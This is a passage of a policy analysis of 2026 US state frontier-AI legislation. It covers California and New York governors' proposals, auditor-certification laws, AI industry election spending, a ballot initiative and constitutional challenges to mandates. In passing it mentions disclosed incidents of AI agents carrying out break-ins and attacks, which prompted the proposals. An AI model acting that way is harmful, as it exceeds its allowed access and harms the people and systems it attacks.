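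The official summary of Newsom's proposals does not include an important part of SB 1047, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. State standards could have a similar effect if legislators required models to meet them before release. Amodei, whose company Newsom would regulate, was more explicit on this point. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length, he argued that the government should block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards, as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

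### The two auditing laws that Newsom signed

The November report contains only recommendations, but Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 into law in September. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organizations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry for AI auditors and requires them to meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity.

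The committee analyzed SB 813 on July 1, before the final amendments. Under that version, a seven-member commission, with two seats reserved for businesses that develop or deploy AI, would have written two kinds of standard. Auditors would have used minimum compliance standards to check whether an AI system met existing state law. Verification organizations would have used advanced safety standards to judge whether a system went well beyond the law, including whether its risk was appropriate given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity of possible harm. In the order he signed later, Newsom wrote that the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for verification organizations, so at least part of this arrangement changed before the bill became law.

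Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one or do anything else about catastrophic risk. The July version of SB 813 also ruled out liability "solely" for failing to meet one of its standards, wording that would have let a court consider the failure alongside other evidence. The committee noted that several California bills had proposed mandatory independent audits but none had become law. SB 813 did not make audits mandatory either, so Newsom still needed to ask his agencies a few weeks later whether the state should require verification.

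The two laws still make a mandate easier to enact. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and finish the groundwork for the other law by December 1. A bill could then simply require developers to pass an assessment, because certified assessors would already exist, and opponents could no longer object, as TechNet did in Illinois, that nobody had set standards for the auditors.

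California and Illinois have in effect each enacted part of a substantive audit duty. Illinois requires audits but does not specify much about the standard auditors must apply. California has begun to develop an outside standard, but no one is required to meet it. If California publishes good standards before Illinois's first audits in 2028, auditors in Illinois could treat them as the "best practices" that the Illinois act mentions. This would make the Illinois law somewhat stronger without another bill. A federal law that preempted the audit requirement in 2027 would prevent this.

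### Hochul's plans

On September 21, three days after Newsom's order, Hochul said New York was exploring AI kill switches. As Edwards describes the idea, either AI companies or the government could turn off a model in an emergency. Who controls the switch matters a great deal, because a company could decline to use its own. SB 1047 required roughly the company-controlled version. Hochul did not commit to either version.

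New York's governor told reporters that the technology was "changing at warp speed" and that the state had to try to get ahead of it. She could ask DIGIT, the office created by the RAISE Act deal, to draft proposals, since it can propose new laws as well as regulations. In late November, while signing a five-year moratorium on the sale of toys with AI chatbots, she said that AI regulation would be a key topic of her State of the State address, the January speech that sets out the governor's agenda for the year, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026).

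That signature shows that Hochul will now ban an AI product outright, but the product is a child's toy, and Tennessee had already shown that such bans imply little about frontier rules. She also did not propose restoring the release ban she had removed from the RAISE Act. That would have required the least drafting, since both chambers had already passed the text, and a governor who now really supported legal safety standards might have started there. So far, her change of position consists of a willingness to explore one idea and a promise to discuss the subject.

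### California's next governor

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Xavier Becerra, the Democrat elected to succeed him, will probably have to sign any mandate. On the day of Newsom's order, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two of the requirements Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

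Becerra became much more definite after the election and the November report. He said California had the country's first frontier safety law but not yet the strongest, and "that begins to change in January." He promised to work quickly with the legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". This clearly commits him to substantive mandates, which he will soon be able to sign into law. Neither Newsom nor Hochul had said anything like it before 2026.

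His statement leaves out limits on recursive self-improvement. He promised only to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which commits him to little. "Robust standards" could mean anything from a strict test before release to a list of documents companies must file.

Newsom, meanwhile, had been considering a special session, which would let legislators take up the proposals before he leaves office. He floated the idea in September, before the report existed, and AVERI and the AI Special Session campaign later urged him to call one. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 26 that he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree first. He had reason to be careful, because a governor can call a special session but can't make legislators pass anything. Miller's *Why a signature Newsom power move flopped in the last days*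 (2026) reported that at the end of the 2026 regular session, legislators had resisted the kind of last-minute demands that had worked for him in earlier years.

In early December, Newsom was planning another executive order to help agencies fast-track new AI regulations before the legislature had passed the underlying laws (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The order could save some months of preparation, but it could not create the duties those laws would impose.

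Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Early bills will be weak evidence of what will become law, because many are placeholders and most change before a vote. The important details are whether a bill lets the state set a minimum standard, what happens to a model that fails, and who chooses the tester. If a bill followed SB 53's schedule, the governor would sign it in autumn 2027 and it would not bind developers until January 2028.

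### Did the incidents change what states would do?

The timing suggests that the incidents influenced both governors. Newsom signed his order nine days after the last of Anthropic's four disclosures, cited such incidents as a reason, and asked for rules that would cover them. Hochul spoke the following week. Both had rejected stronger duties when the danger was mostly hypothetical, and both reconsidered after the embarrassing incidents. Newsom's shift is consistent with his 2024 call for empirical evidence before regulating.

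But the politics had begun to change before the first disclosure on July 30. Illinois legislators passed the state's audit requirement in May, and Amodei published his essay calling for binding rules in June. The California Senate had approved SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the Assembly committee took it up on July 1. The incidents probably sped up a shift that more capable models had already started, so the shift looks more durable than if the incidents alone had caused it.

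The incidents alone explain Becerra's change of position less well than they explain the other governors' proposals. He knew about the break-ins in September but would not commit himself. By November he had won an election and received a detailed plan from experts, in the same week that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. Candidates often avoid commitments that might lose them votes or donors, so his earlier silence may tell us little about his views. It does suggest that an alarming event may not be enough to make a politician commit without a worked-out proposal and a safe time to adopt it.

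The industry's position had also changed. Most of the large developers opposed SB 1047 when Newsom vetoed it. By September 2026 some of their leaders were asking for regulation, so he could propose it with much less political risk. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation, a friendly statement that does not endorse state-ordered shutdowns or a cap on automated research. Technology trade associations opposed even SB 813, which requires nothing of developers. They will presumably fight a mandate much harder, and no governor has faced that fight since the incidents.

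Newsom also has personal reasons to sound tough. Both Kuang and the CalMatters story describe him as a likely presidential candidate, and he attacked President Trump when he released the November report in Washington. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), he called on Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A departing governor can make such proposals at little political risk, because he won't have to deal with the lobbying over the bill or answer for companies that leave the state.

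The proposals deserve to be taken seriously despite Newsom's national ambitions. He had the same ambitions in 2024, when they seemed to favor keeping technology donors happy. If they now favor strict regulation, he believes the political rewards have changed, and other ambitious Democrats will notice. Although his motives are a good reason to doubt his sincerity, they give little reason to expect the next governor to behave differently.

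The last expert report gives a better reason for doubt. In 2025 Newsom's working group recommended third-party assessment of developers' claims, but SB 53 became law without an audit requirement. That recommendation would have imposed the most on developers, and it was the one left out. The same could happen in 2027, most easily to the cap on automated research and the state's power to assign auditors. Shorter deadlines and broader incident reports, both disclosure rules, are the most likely to survive.

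However, the 2027 legislation starts from a better position than SB 53 did. If Becerra keeps his promise, the legislature has to do roughly what it did in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, this time with stronger evidence of danger and less united opposition. Any members who backed SB 1047 expecting a veto would have to decide again, knowing that the bill would become law. Even so, California now seems more likely than not to enact at least one substantive mandate in 2027, most plausibly independent verification against a minimum standard set by the state. That forecast would have been hard to defend before the summer of 2026. A mandate in New York is much less certain because Hochul has promised so little.

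A lot depends on whether legislators still care by the autumn of 2027, when the final votes would probably come. The break-ins were alarming but killed nobody, and after a quiet year legislators could move on to jobs, electricity prices and children's use of chatbots, which affect their voters more directly. A quiet year seems unlikely, given how fast the models are improving. But repeated incidents, even if they hold legislators' attention, may not help the stronger clauses much, because each one also gives Congress a reason to act and the industry a reason to ask for a single national rule.

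## Industry spending, elections and public opinion

State legislators who consider a frontier mandate in 2027 will know that AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. Most of their 2026 spending went to congressional races, where it had little success in close contests. They spent less on state races, but nearly all the legislative candidates they favored in California won. The California results are more relevant to what states would do without preemption.

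### Who spent the money

Much of the money passed through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, supports state AI legislation and opposes freezing it unless there are adequate federal safeguards.

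The congressional totals below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The California totals come from Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (2026).

| Group | Main source of money | Races | Spent in the 2026 cycle |
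|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Congress | $37.3 million |
| Public First's Democratic and Republican arms | Public First Action | Congress | $26.4 million |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen and Tim Draper | California legislature | $24 million |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | California legislature | $17 million |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million, but Citation Needed finds $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

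Four people gave about 93 percent of the disclosed money. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025.

Public First's funders are harder to identify. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2026, and gifts in June from several Anthropic employees, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike. But about three quarters of the $20.7 million that the network's Democratic arm had raised by September came directly from Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

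Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). However, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the group from spending the money on elections. Other donors, mostly unnamed, must therefore have paid for the group's campaign spending, although Anthropic's gift left more of their money free for it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this lack of disclosure, which is awkward for a network that campaigns for transparency.

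### Money in state races

By August 2026, AI companies had put more than $20 million into state races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to a count that Jenkins cites. AI groups had spent $55.5 million on federal races by then.

Meta has been the most open about wanting to influence state AI laws. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that the company set up two committees to counter what it called a flood of burdensome state AI bills. But the $65 million is what Meta put into the committees, and the August count for the whole industry was only about a third of that.

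Leading the Future played a smaller part in state politics. It endorsed 18 Republican legislative candidates in eight states, including Michigan and Utah, where legislators had introduced frontier bills. It also spent $800,000 on a candidate for governor of Kansas and pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Both networks evidently thought they could work with him, so his campaign can't be used to measure the influence of either.

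The money seems to have mattered most in California. Wolffe reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat union-backed progressives. Grow California and California Leads together accounted for 30 percent of all outside spending on legislative races in a record year. At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats.

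One of them, Mark Pulido, defeated the labor leader Ada Briceño in an Assembly primary in June. Briceño had the state party's endorsement and led Pulido in her own polls in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million to attack her and promote him, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. She blames the spending for her defeat, and her polls and the timing support that explanation, though candidates rarely attribute a loss to their own failings.

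KQED reported after the June primaries that most of the candidates Silicon Valley favored "up and down the ballot" had fallen short. Voters know much less about Assembly candidates than about candidates for governor, so advertising probably has more effect in legislative races. An industry that wants to stop state AI laws may get more from spending a few million dollars on those races than on a Senate race.

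These races were not about frontier safety. Airbnb and Larsen have interests of their own, and a moderate Democrat may be friendly to business and still want AI models tested. But nine seats could matter in a close vote. SB 1047 received 48 votes in the Assembly, where 41 make a majority. If all nine new members sat in the Assembly, had replaced supporters of SB 1047 and voted against a similar bill, that bill would get 39 votes and fail. That is the worst case for the bill, since some of the nine may sit in the Senate, some may have replaced opponents, and Democrats also took seats from Republicans in November.

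### The Bores and Wiener campaigns

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, announced US House campaigns in the same week of October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Their races looked like a natural test of whether the industry would punish legislators for sponsoring frontier safety bills.

Leading the Future tried to punish Bores. Its Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him in the primary for New York's 12th District, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The network spent nothing against any other candidate that cycle. Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting Bores, and several smaller groups also helped him. By June, Transformer had recorded $186,000 in donations to Bores from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to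 pay for the ads against him.

Bores lost the primary on June 23, finishing a close second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the result does not show that voters punished Bores for it. Lasher also supported a moratorium on building data centers.

The side with more money did not win either. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and the $15 million in supportive advertising may explain the rise as well as any backlash does. But it is hard to argue that Bores was less popular after the attack than before it.

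The head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) in June that the race was the only election so far in which both sides of the AI industry had fought over the same seat. A legislator elsewhere who sponsored a strong bill could face the $8 million in opposition spending without getting the $15 million in support.

Wiener's result can't show what an industry campaign would have done to him, because Leading the Future spent nothing against him, although his bill, SB 1047, was much stricter than the RAISE Act that Hochul signed. Public First's Democratic arm spent nothing for him either. Leading the Future may have thought Wiener too strong to beat, or it may have decided that making an expensive example of one candidate was enough.

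In a smaller, state-level test, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his primary for the state Senate in June despite defying both the AI industry and the president. His transparency bill had failed after the White House opposed it, and he criticized AI super PACs during his campaign. He told Axios that he would keep working on AI in the state Senate.

### The November results

Leading the Future became more cautious after the New York race. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

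White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that super PACs from the two industries had backed the loser in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. About two thirds of the industries' $250 million came from crypto, so this record mostly reflects crypto spending. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, also shows why the high win rates such groups advertise mean little. Fairshake, the crypto network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

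The elections weren't a clear victory for the pro-safety side either. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests that the main cause was a bad year for Republicans. The industry's results were mixed earlier in the year, when the parties weren't running against each other. Fortune (2026) wrote that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March, but Texas Tribune (2026) credits an ad from Leading the Future's Republican arm with helping Chris Gober win a congressional nomination in Texas. In the Texas runoffs in May, all four candidates backed by AI money won, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* shows that three of them had Public First's support.

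The governors' races matter more for state legislation than most of these contests. Democrats gained the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Democrats already controlled Nevada's legislature before the election, so the state may now have full Democratic control, like the three states with frontier safety laws. Republicans controlled the other four legislatures, so Democratic governors there might never receive a frontier bill to sign.

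The gains also included none of the six states where the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had lobbied against AI bills. Those states' Republican governors will face much the same pressure in 2027 as in 2026, unless the president's influence over his party has weakened. In California, voters removed several Republican legislators, but Becerra's election as governor probably matters more, because the governor was the obstacle in 2024.

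### What voters want

Voters have shown hostility to the AI industry. Stan reports that they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two ads between 2020 and 2024 that mentioned Big Tech.

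The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry, but its argument from the ads is sensible. Campaigns poll and test a message before spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on it, so its use in 136 races is decent evidence that it worked in private polls. The industry's own ads also suggest that being pro-AI doesn't win votes, since researchers told Jenkins that most ads from AI super PACs don't discuss AI at all. The Texas ad for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and only mentioned supporting technology investment to "defeat China".

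None of this shows that voters want frontier mandates. The most common themes in the Democratic ads were data centers, the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers or talked about protecting children, but a legislator could satisfy most voters with these concerns by passing a law on electricity bills or chatbots. This supports Leicht's forecast that public concern about AI will produce laws on subjects other than frontier safety.

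Polls can't show whether the public supports substantive mandates unless their questions describe a specific duty. Someone who wants "AI safety rules" could be satisfied with either SB 53 or SB 1047. Questions about preemption are even easier to slant. The same person might prefer "one national standard" to "50 conflicting state laws" and also object to Congress "stopping your state from protecting you". Industry groups and safety advocates both commission polls, and each can choose the wording that favors its position.

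A more useful poll question would name the duty and its drawback. For example, it could ask whether the state should block a model that fails an independent test even if people in other states can use it. The poll would also need to break down answers by party, since Republican legislators who resist the White House have to win Republican primaries. And it would have to measure whether people care enough about the issue to change their vote, because legislators can safely ignore a large majority that cares more about other issues.

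Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* argues that Trump's order against state AI laws goes against what voters in both red and blue states want. That plausibly describes general attitudes, but people can oppose preemption without caring whether their state passes a frontier law. In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

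### Going around the governor

In California and many other states, citizens can propose a law by petition and put it to a popular vote. The governor can't veto these initiatives, so they avoid the kind of veto that stopped SB 1047.

Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed an initiative that would have gone further than any state bill discussed so far. Alexander Oldham, a California resident, filed the original in December 2025 and an amended text, numbered 25-0034A1, on January 5, 2026. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the California legislature, summarized its main provisions:

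- A new seven-member California AI Safety Commission would review each company's plan for preventing harm and could revoke its annual certification, judging it against the best practices the commission had identified.
- The commission could delay an increase in a model's capabilities in limited circumstances, and issue emergency orders to prevent an imminent catastrophe.
- Fines could reach 20 percent of a company's revenue from California. Executives could owe up to $1 million per knowing violation, and some willful conduct would carry two to six years in prison.
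- Private individuals and organizations could sue companies that broke the rules.

Those powers would have covered the upper half of the ladder in some form. Until the commission wrote its own definitions, "catastrophic harm" would have included an AI system causing, or being about to cause, ten deaths. Existing state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The analyst expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would pay.

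The draft initiative covered only companies that kept their main frontier research in California or had at least 100 people working on frontier AI there, a condition SB 53 does not have. A developer could have escaped the initiative by moving its researchers to another state while still selling to Californians. The threat of such moves makes governors nervous, and the analyst warned that companies might change their research and investment decisions in response to the initiative.

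The commission has not been created. Two weeks after the November election, Newsom's advisers were still recommending that the state acquire such powers. Filing an initiative costs little, so a filing alone is not evidence of public support. Qualifying for the ballot takes more than half a million valid signatures, which usually means paying people to collect them. Supporters then need enough money to answer an opposition campaign to which companies can give unlimited amounts.

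An initiative can still be useful as a threat. In 2018 a real estate developer, Alastair Mactaggart, withdrew a privacy initiative after California's legislature passed a privacy law that he could accept. Safety advocates with enough money could try the same with a frontier mandate if Becerra or the legislature stalled. They could also try it in Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah and Nebraska, which allow citizens to propose statutes, but not in New York, which doesn't, or in Illinois, which allows binding initiatives only on the structure of its legislature.

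### Would industry money keep states to disclosure?

Industry spending could keep states from going beyond disclosure laws by helping to unseat legislators who favor mandates, or by making those in office afraid to support mandates. Election results show only the first effect.

Leading the Future was designed largely to influence lawmakers. Sledge describes the model it took from crypto, which is to build a huge fund, punish candidates who support rules the group dislikes and reward friendly ones in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The group doesn't need to win many races to do this. Spending on safe seats can buy some goodwill. Unspent money can also worry lawmakers, and Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

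Successful deterrence is hard to observe because it leaves little evidence. A legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may never introduce the bill, or may remove the release ban before anyone outside the office sees a draft. If asked why, the legislator will probably cite innovation or the need for a national standard, and may sincerely believe it. Most bills fail anyway, so even a sharp fall in the number of strong bills would have several possible explanations. Bores's near miss doesn't prove that the attack on him failed, because it was also aimed at every legislator who watched it.

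The limited evidence suggests that the deterrent is weaker than it was in early 2026. White argues that much of these groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the November losses reduced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Illinois passed its audit requirement two months after heavy technology-industry spending in the state's primaries, but OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, so the vote was a poor test of whether legislators would defy the industry. No legislature has passed a frontier mandate over the united opposition of the leading developers since Leading the Future began.

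The developers may not be united next time either. Anthropic employees helped pay for Bores's campaign, even though a mandate would regulate their company, and Public First has shown that it will spend more than Leading the Future to defend a bill's sponsor. At state level, the balance of spending looks much worse for safety advocates. Meta, Google and Larsen had spent heavily in California's legislative races, while nearly all of Public First's recorded spending went to candidates for Congress. This split is hard to reconcile with how highly advocates say they value state authority.

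The claim that industry money would limit every state to disclosure requirements is too strong. Becerra promised a mandate despite that money, and voters gave legislators little reason to defend the AI industry. More likely, legislators friendly to the industry would help remove a bill's most demanding clauses, such as state assignment of auditors, and then vote for what is still called a mandate. California's nine business-backed Democrats will be worth watching in committee, where few voters follow amendments.

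The timing could also favor the industry. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, argues that public backlash and fear of industry money take effect at different speeds, and that the best time to pass an AI law is just after the midterms, before the next primaries approach. California's usual schedule fits that timing badly. By the final votes in autumn 2027, Assembly members will already be preparing for primaries in early 2028, and Leading the Future will have had almost a year to raise more money.

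## Courts, enforcement and the capacity of state agencies

If California or New York enacts a frontier mandate in 2027, the state will probably have to defend it in court and then find people able to enforce it. No court appears to have ruled on the California, New York or Illinois frontier law, and no state appears to have imposed a penalty under one. The best evidence comes from rulings on laws about other products, such as pork and social media, and from California's first year with SB 53.

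### What the pork ruling leaves to states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts read that grant as also limiting what states may do when Congress has passed nothing, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly bars states from favoring local businesses over outsiders, which the frontier AI laws don't do. Opponents would have to argue instead that a mandate controls business in other states, or that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily for its local benefit.

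The Supreme Court considered both arguments in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale in their state of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever farmers raised them. Californians import nearly all of their pork, so most of the cost fell on producers in other places. The Court rejected the producers' claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce outside the state in practice. It left open a narrower objection to laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state.

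The justices were less clear about burdens. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The pork producers lost 5–4, but six justices wanted to keep some form of this balancing test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Justice Barrett, one of those five, still voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh dollars against a moral objection to cruelty.

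A frontier mandate aims to prevent deaths and damage, which are easier to weigh against compliance costs, so a court might be more willing to weigh them than it was in the pork case. That doesn't obviously help developers, since a credible risk of mass casualties would outweigh even very large compliance costs. Developers would probably dispute that the risk is credible and argue that the state had no evidence its rule would reduce it.

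Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that the pork ruling doesn't protect state rules on frontier models (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). He argues that pork producers could serve California without remaking their whole operation, but a developer can't afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rule would change or delay the model that everyone in the country gets.

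This argument is strongest against rules about how a company trains its models. It is weaker against audit requirements, because an audit doesn't change the model, and against release bans, which can apply only to one state's users. Developers would need several training runs only if states made contradictory demands, and so far a company that meets the strictest state's rules meets them all. The pork producers lost their case after making a similar claim, that California would force changes throughout a national supply chain.

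Frazier also argues that threats to national security place frontier models exclusively under federal authority. This is a serious policy argument, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to preempt state laws. A judge would have trouble using it to strike one down while Congress has passed nothing.

The same mandate would be somewhat safer from a Commerce Clause challenge in California than in any other state, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A California rule on how these companies test models mostly regulates conduct inside the state, while New York and Illinois have to rely on their power over products offered to their residents.

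### The objection to compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Every frontier AI law that states have enacted consists largely of duties to publish and report, so this limit threatens all of them.

Four rulings matter most:

- *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer whose advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.
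- *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) blocked a California law that made pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded abortions. The Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't offer and a subject that was anything but uncontroversial.
- *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar material. The federal appeals court for the western states found that the law probably violated the First Amendment by compelling opinions on contested subjects.
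- *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), from the same court, blocked a requirement that online companies assess and report whether their services could expose children to harmful material.

The two most recent cases should worry California, because its frontier law also requires technology companies to write about risk. A developer could argue that experts disagree about whether AI might cause a catastrophe, so requiring it to publish its assessment forces it to take a side. The state would answer that a safety framework describes a company's own engineering practices, much as a chemical plant's emergency plan does, and that the law doesn't require an opinion about anyone's speech. The state seems to have the slightly stronger argument.

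SB 53 is weak because it lets each company decide what its framework says, but this also helps protect the law in court, since no company has to endorse the state's view. Requiring frameworks to reach particular conclusions would make them more useful but the law harder to defend.

Xavier Becerra was the named defendant in the clinic case, which he lost as California's attorney general. As governor, he may soon have to decide which disclosures to write into a new frontier AI law.

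### Hochul's accuracy-warning veto

The objection can also stop a bill before any court reviews it. On November 20, 2026, Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI service to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". New York's legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them.

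The bill's warning requirement was very mild. ChatGPT already shows such a warning, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, has one in its terms of service. But trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies warned of constitutional violations, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Governor Hochul. She wrote that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would cover artistic and expressive work not meant to be factual, and concluded that it might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges".

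Her objection that the bill was too broad had merit, because a warning about accuracy makes little sense on a tool for writing fiction. But she could have sought a chapter amendment limiting the bill to factual uses, just as she used one to rewrite the RAISE Act. Campbell reports that one sponsor, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, still hopes to agree on such a compromise next year. The constitutional argument may have been her real reason or a respectable way to side with the companies lobbying her.

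The veto is poor evidence of how Hochul would respond to frontier disclosure requirements. She did not find this objection decisive when she signed the RAISE Act, which requires far more speech from far fewer companies. But the veto does show that a governor can treat a possible lawsuit as sufficient reason to refuse even a one-line notice, and opponents of a stronger frontier bill will certainly raise that prospect.

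### Duties to speak and duties to act

Disclosure mandates may be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than duties to test a model or to be able to shut it down. Those duties mostly regulate what a company does, and courts generally let states regulate commercial conduct even when this incidentally limits speech. Legislators nevertheless tend to regard disclosure as the cautious choice. The California Assembly distinguished the two kinds of rule when it analyzed a July 2025 draft of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, while the draft required them only to disclose whether they could.

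Developers would reply that a model's output is speech, so banning the model's release is censorship. Courts haven't settled this. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The answer would depend largely on why a state wanted to block a release. If the concern is that the model can break into computer networks, the state is regulating an action. The developer has a better argument if the concern is that the model can explain how to make a pathogen, because the danger then lies in the information.

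The ratings below are rough judgments of how the main legal challenges would affect each duty on the ladder, since no court has applied these doctrines to a frontier AI law.

| Duty | Strongest legal challenge | How serious it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compelled speech | Moderate, and greater if the state dictates conclusions |
| Report incidents | Compelled speech | Low, because the reports go confidentially to officials |
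| Submit to an audit | Burden on interstate commerce | Low, though publishing the auditor's findings adds a speech objection |
| Meet a state standard | Burden on interstate commerce, or vagueness if the wording is loose | Moderate, and greater if states' standards conflict |
| Withhold an unsafe model | Restriction of speech, or control of commerce elsewhere | Moderate if the ban covers only releases in the state |
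| Shut down on order | Lack of due process, or control of commerce elsewhere | High unless the power is narrow and the company gets a prompt hearing |

Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and a developer might argue that a ban on "unreasonable" risk is too vague to do so. Negligence law has used similar language for centuries, so the challenge looks weak unless the statute adds criminal penalties.

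Emergency shutdowns also raise a due process issue, because officials would act before a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted this for dangerous goods in 1908, when it let Chicago seize rotten poultry from a cold-storage company without a prior hearing because the company could sue afterward. That seizure was local, but if California ordered a San Francisco company to halt a model, users everywhere would lose it, possibly including federal agencies. If New York gave the company the same order, it would be regulating computers and customers with no connection to the state, which is close to what the pork ruling left open to challenge. New York would be on firmer ground ordering the company to stop serving New Yorkers.

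Litigation can also weaken a mandate by delaying it. California enacted the children's online safety law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta* in 2022, and a judge blocked it the following year, months before it was due to take effect. A frontier mandate that courts eventually upheld could still be blocked during the years when it mattered most. However, judges usually try to strike down only the unlawful provision, so a successful challenge to a publication requirement need not invalidate a testing requirement.

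### The Justice Department's lawsuits

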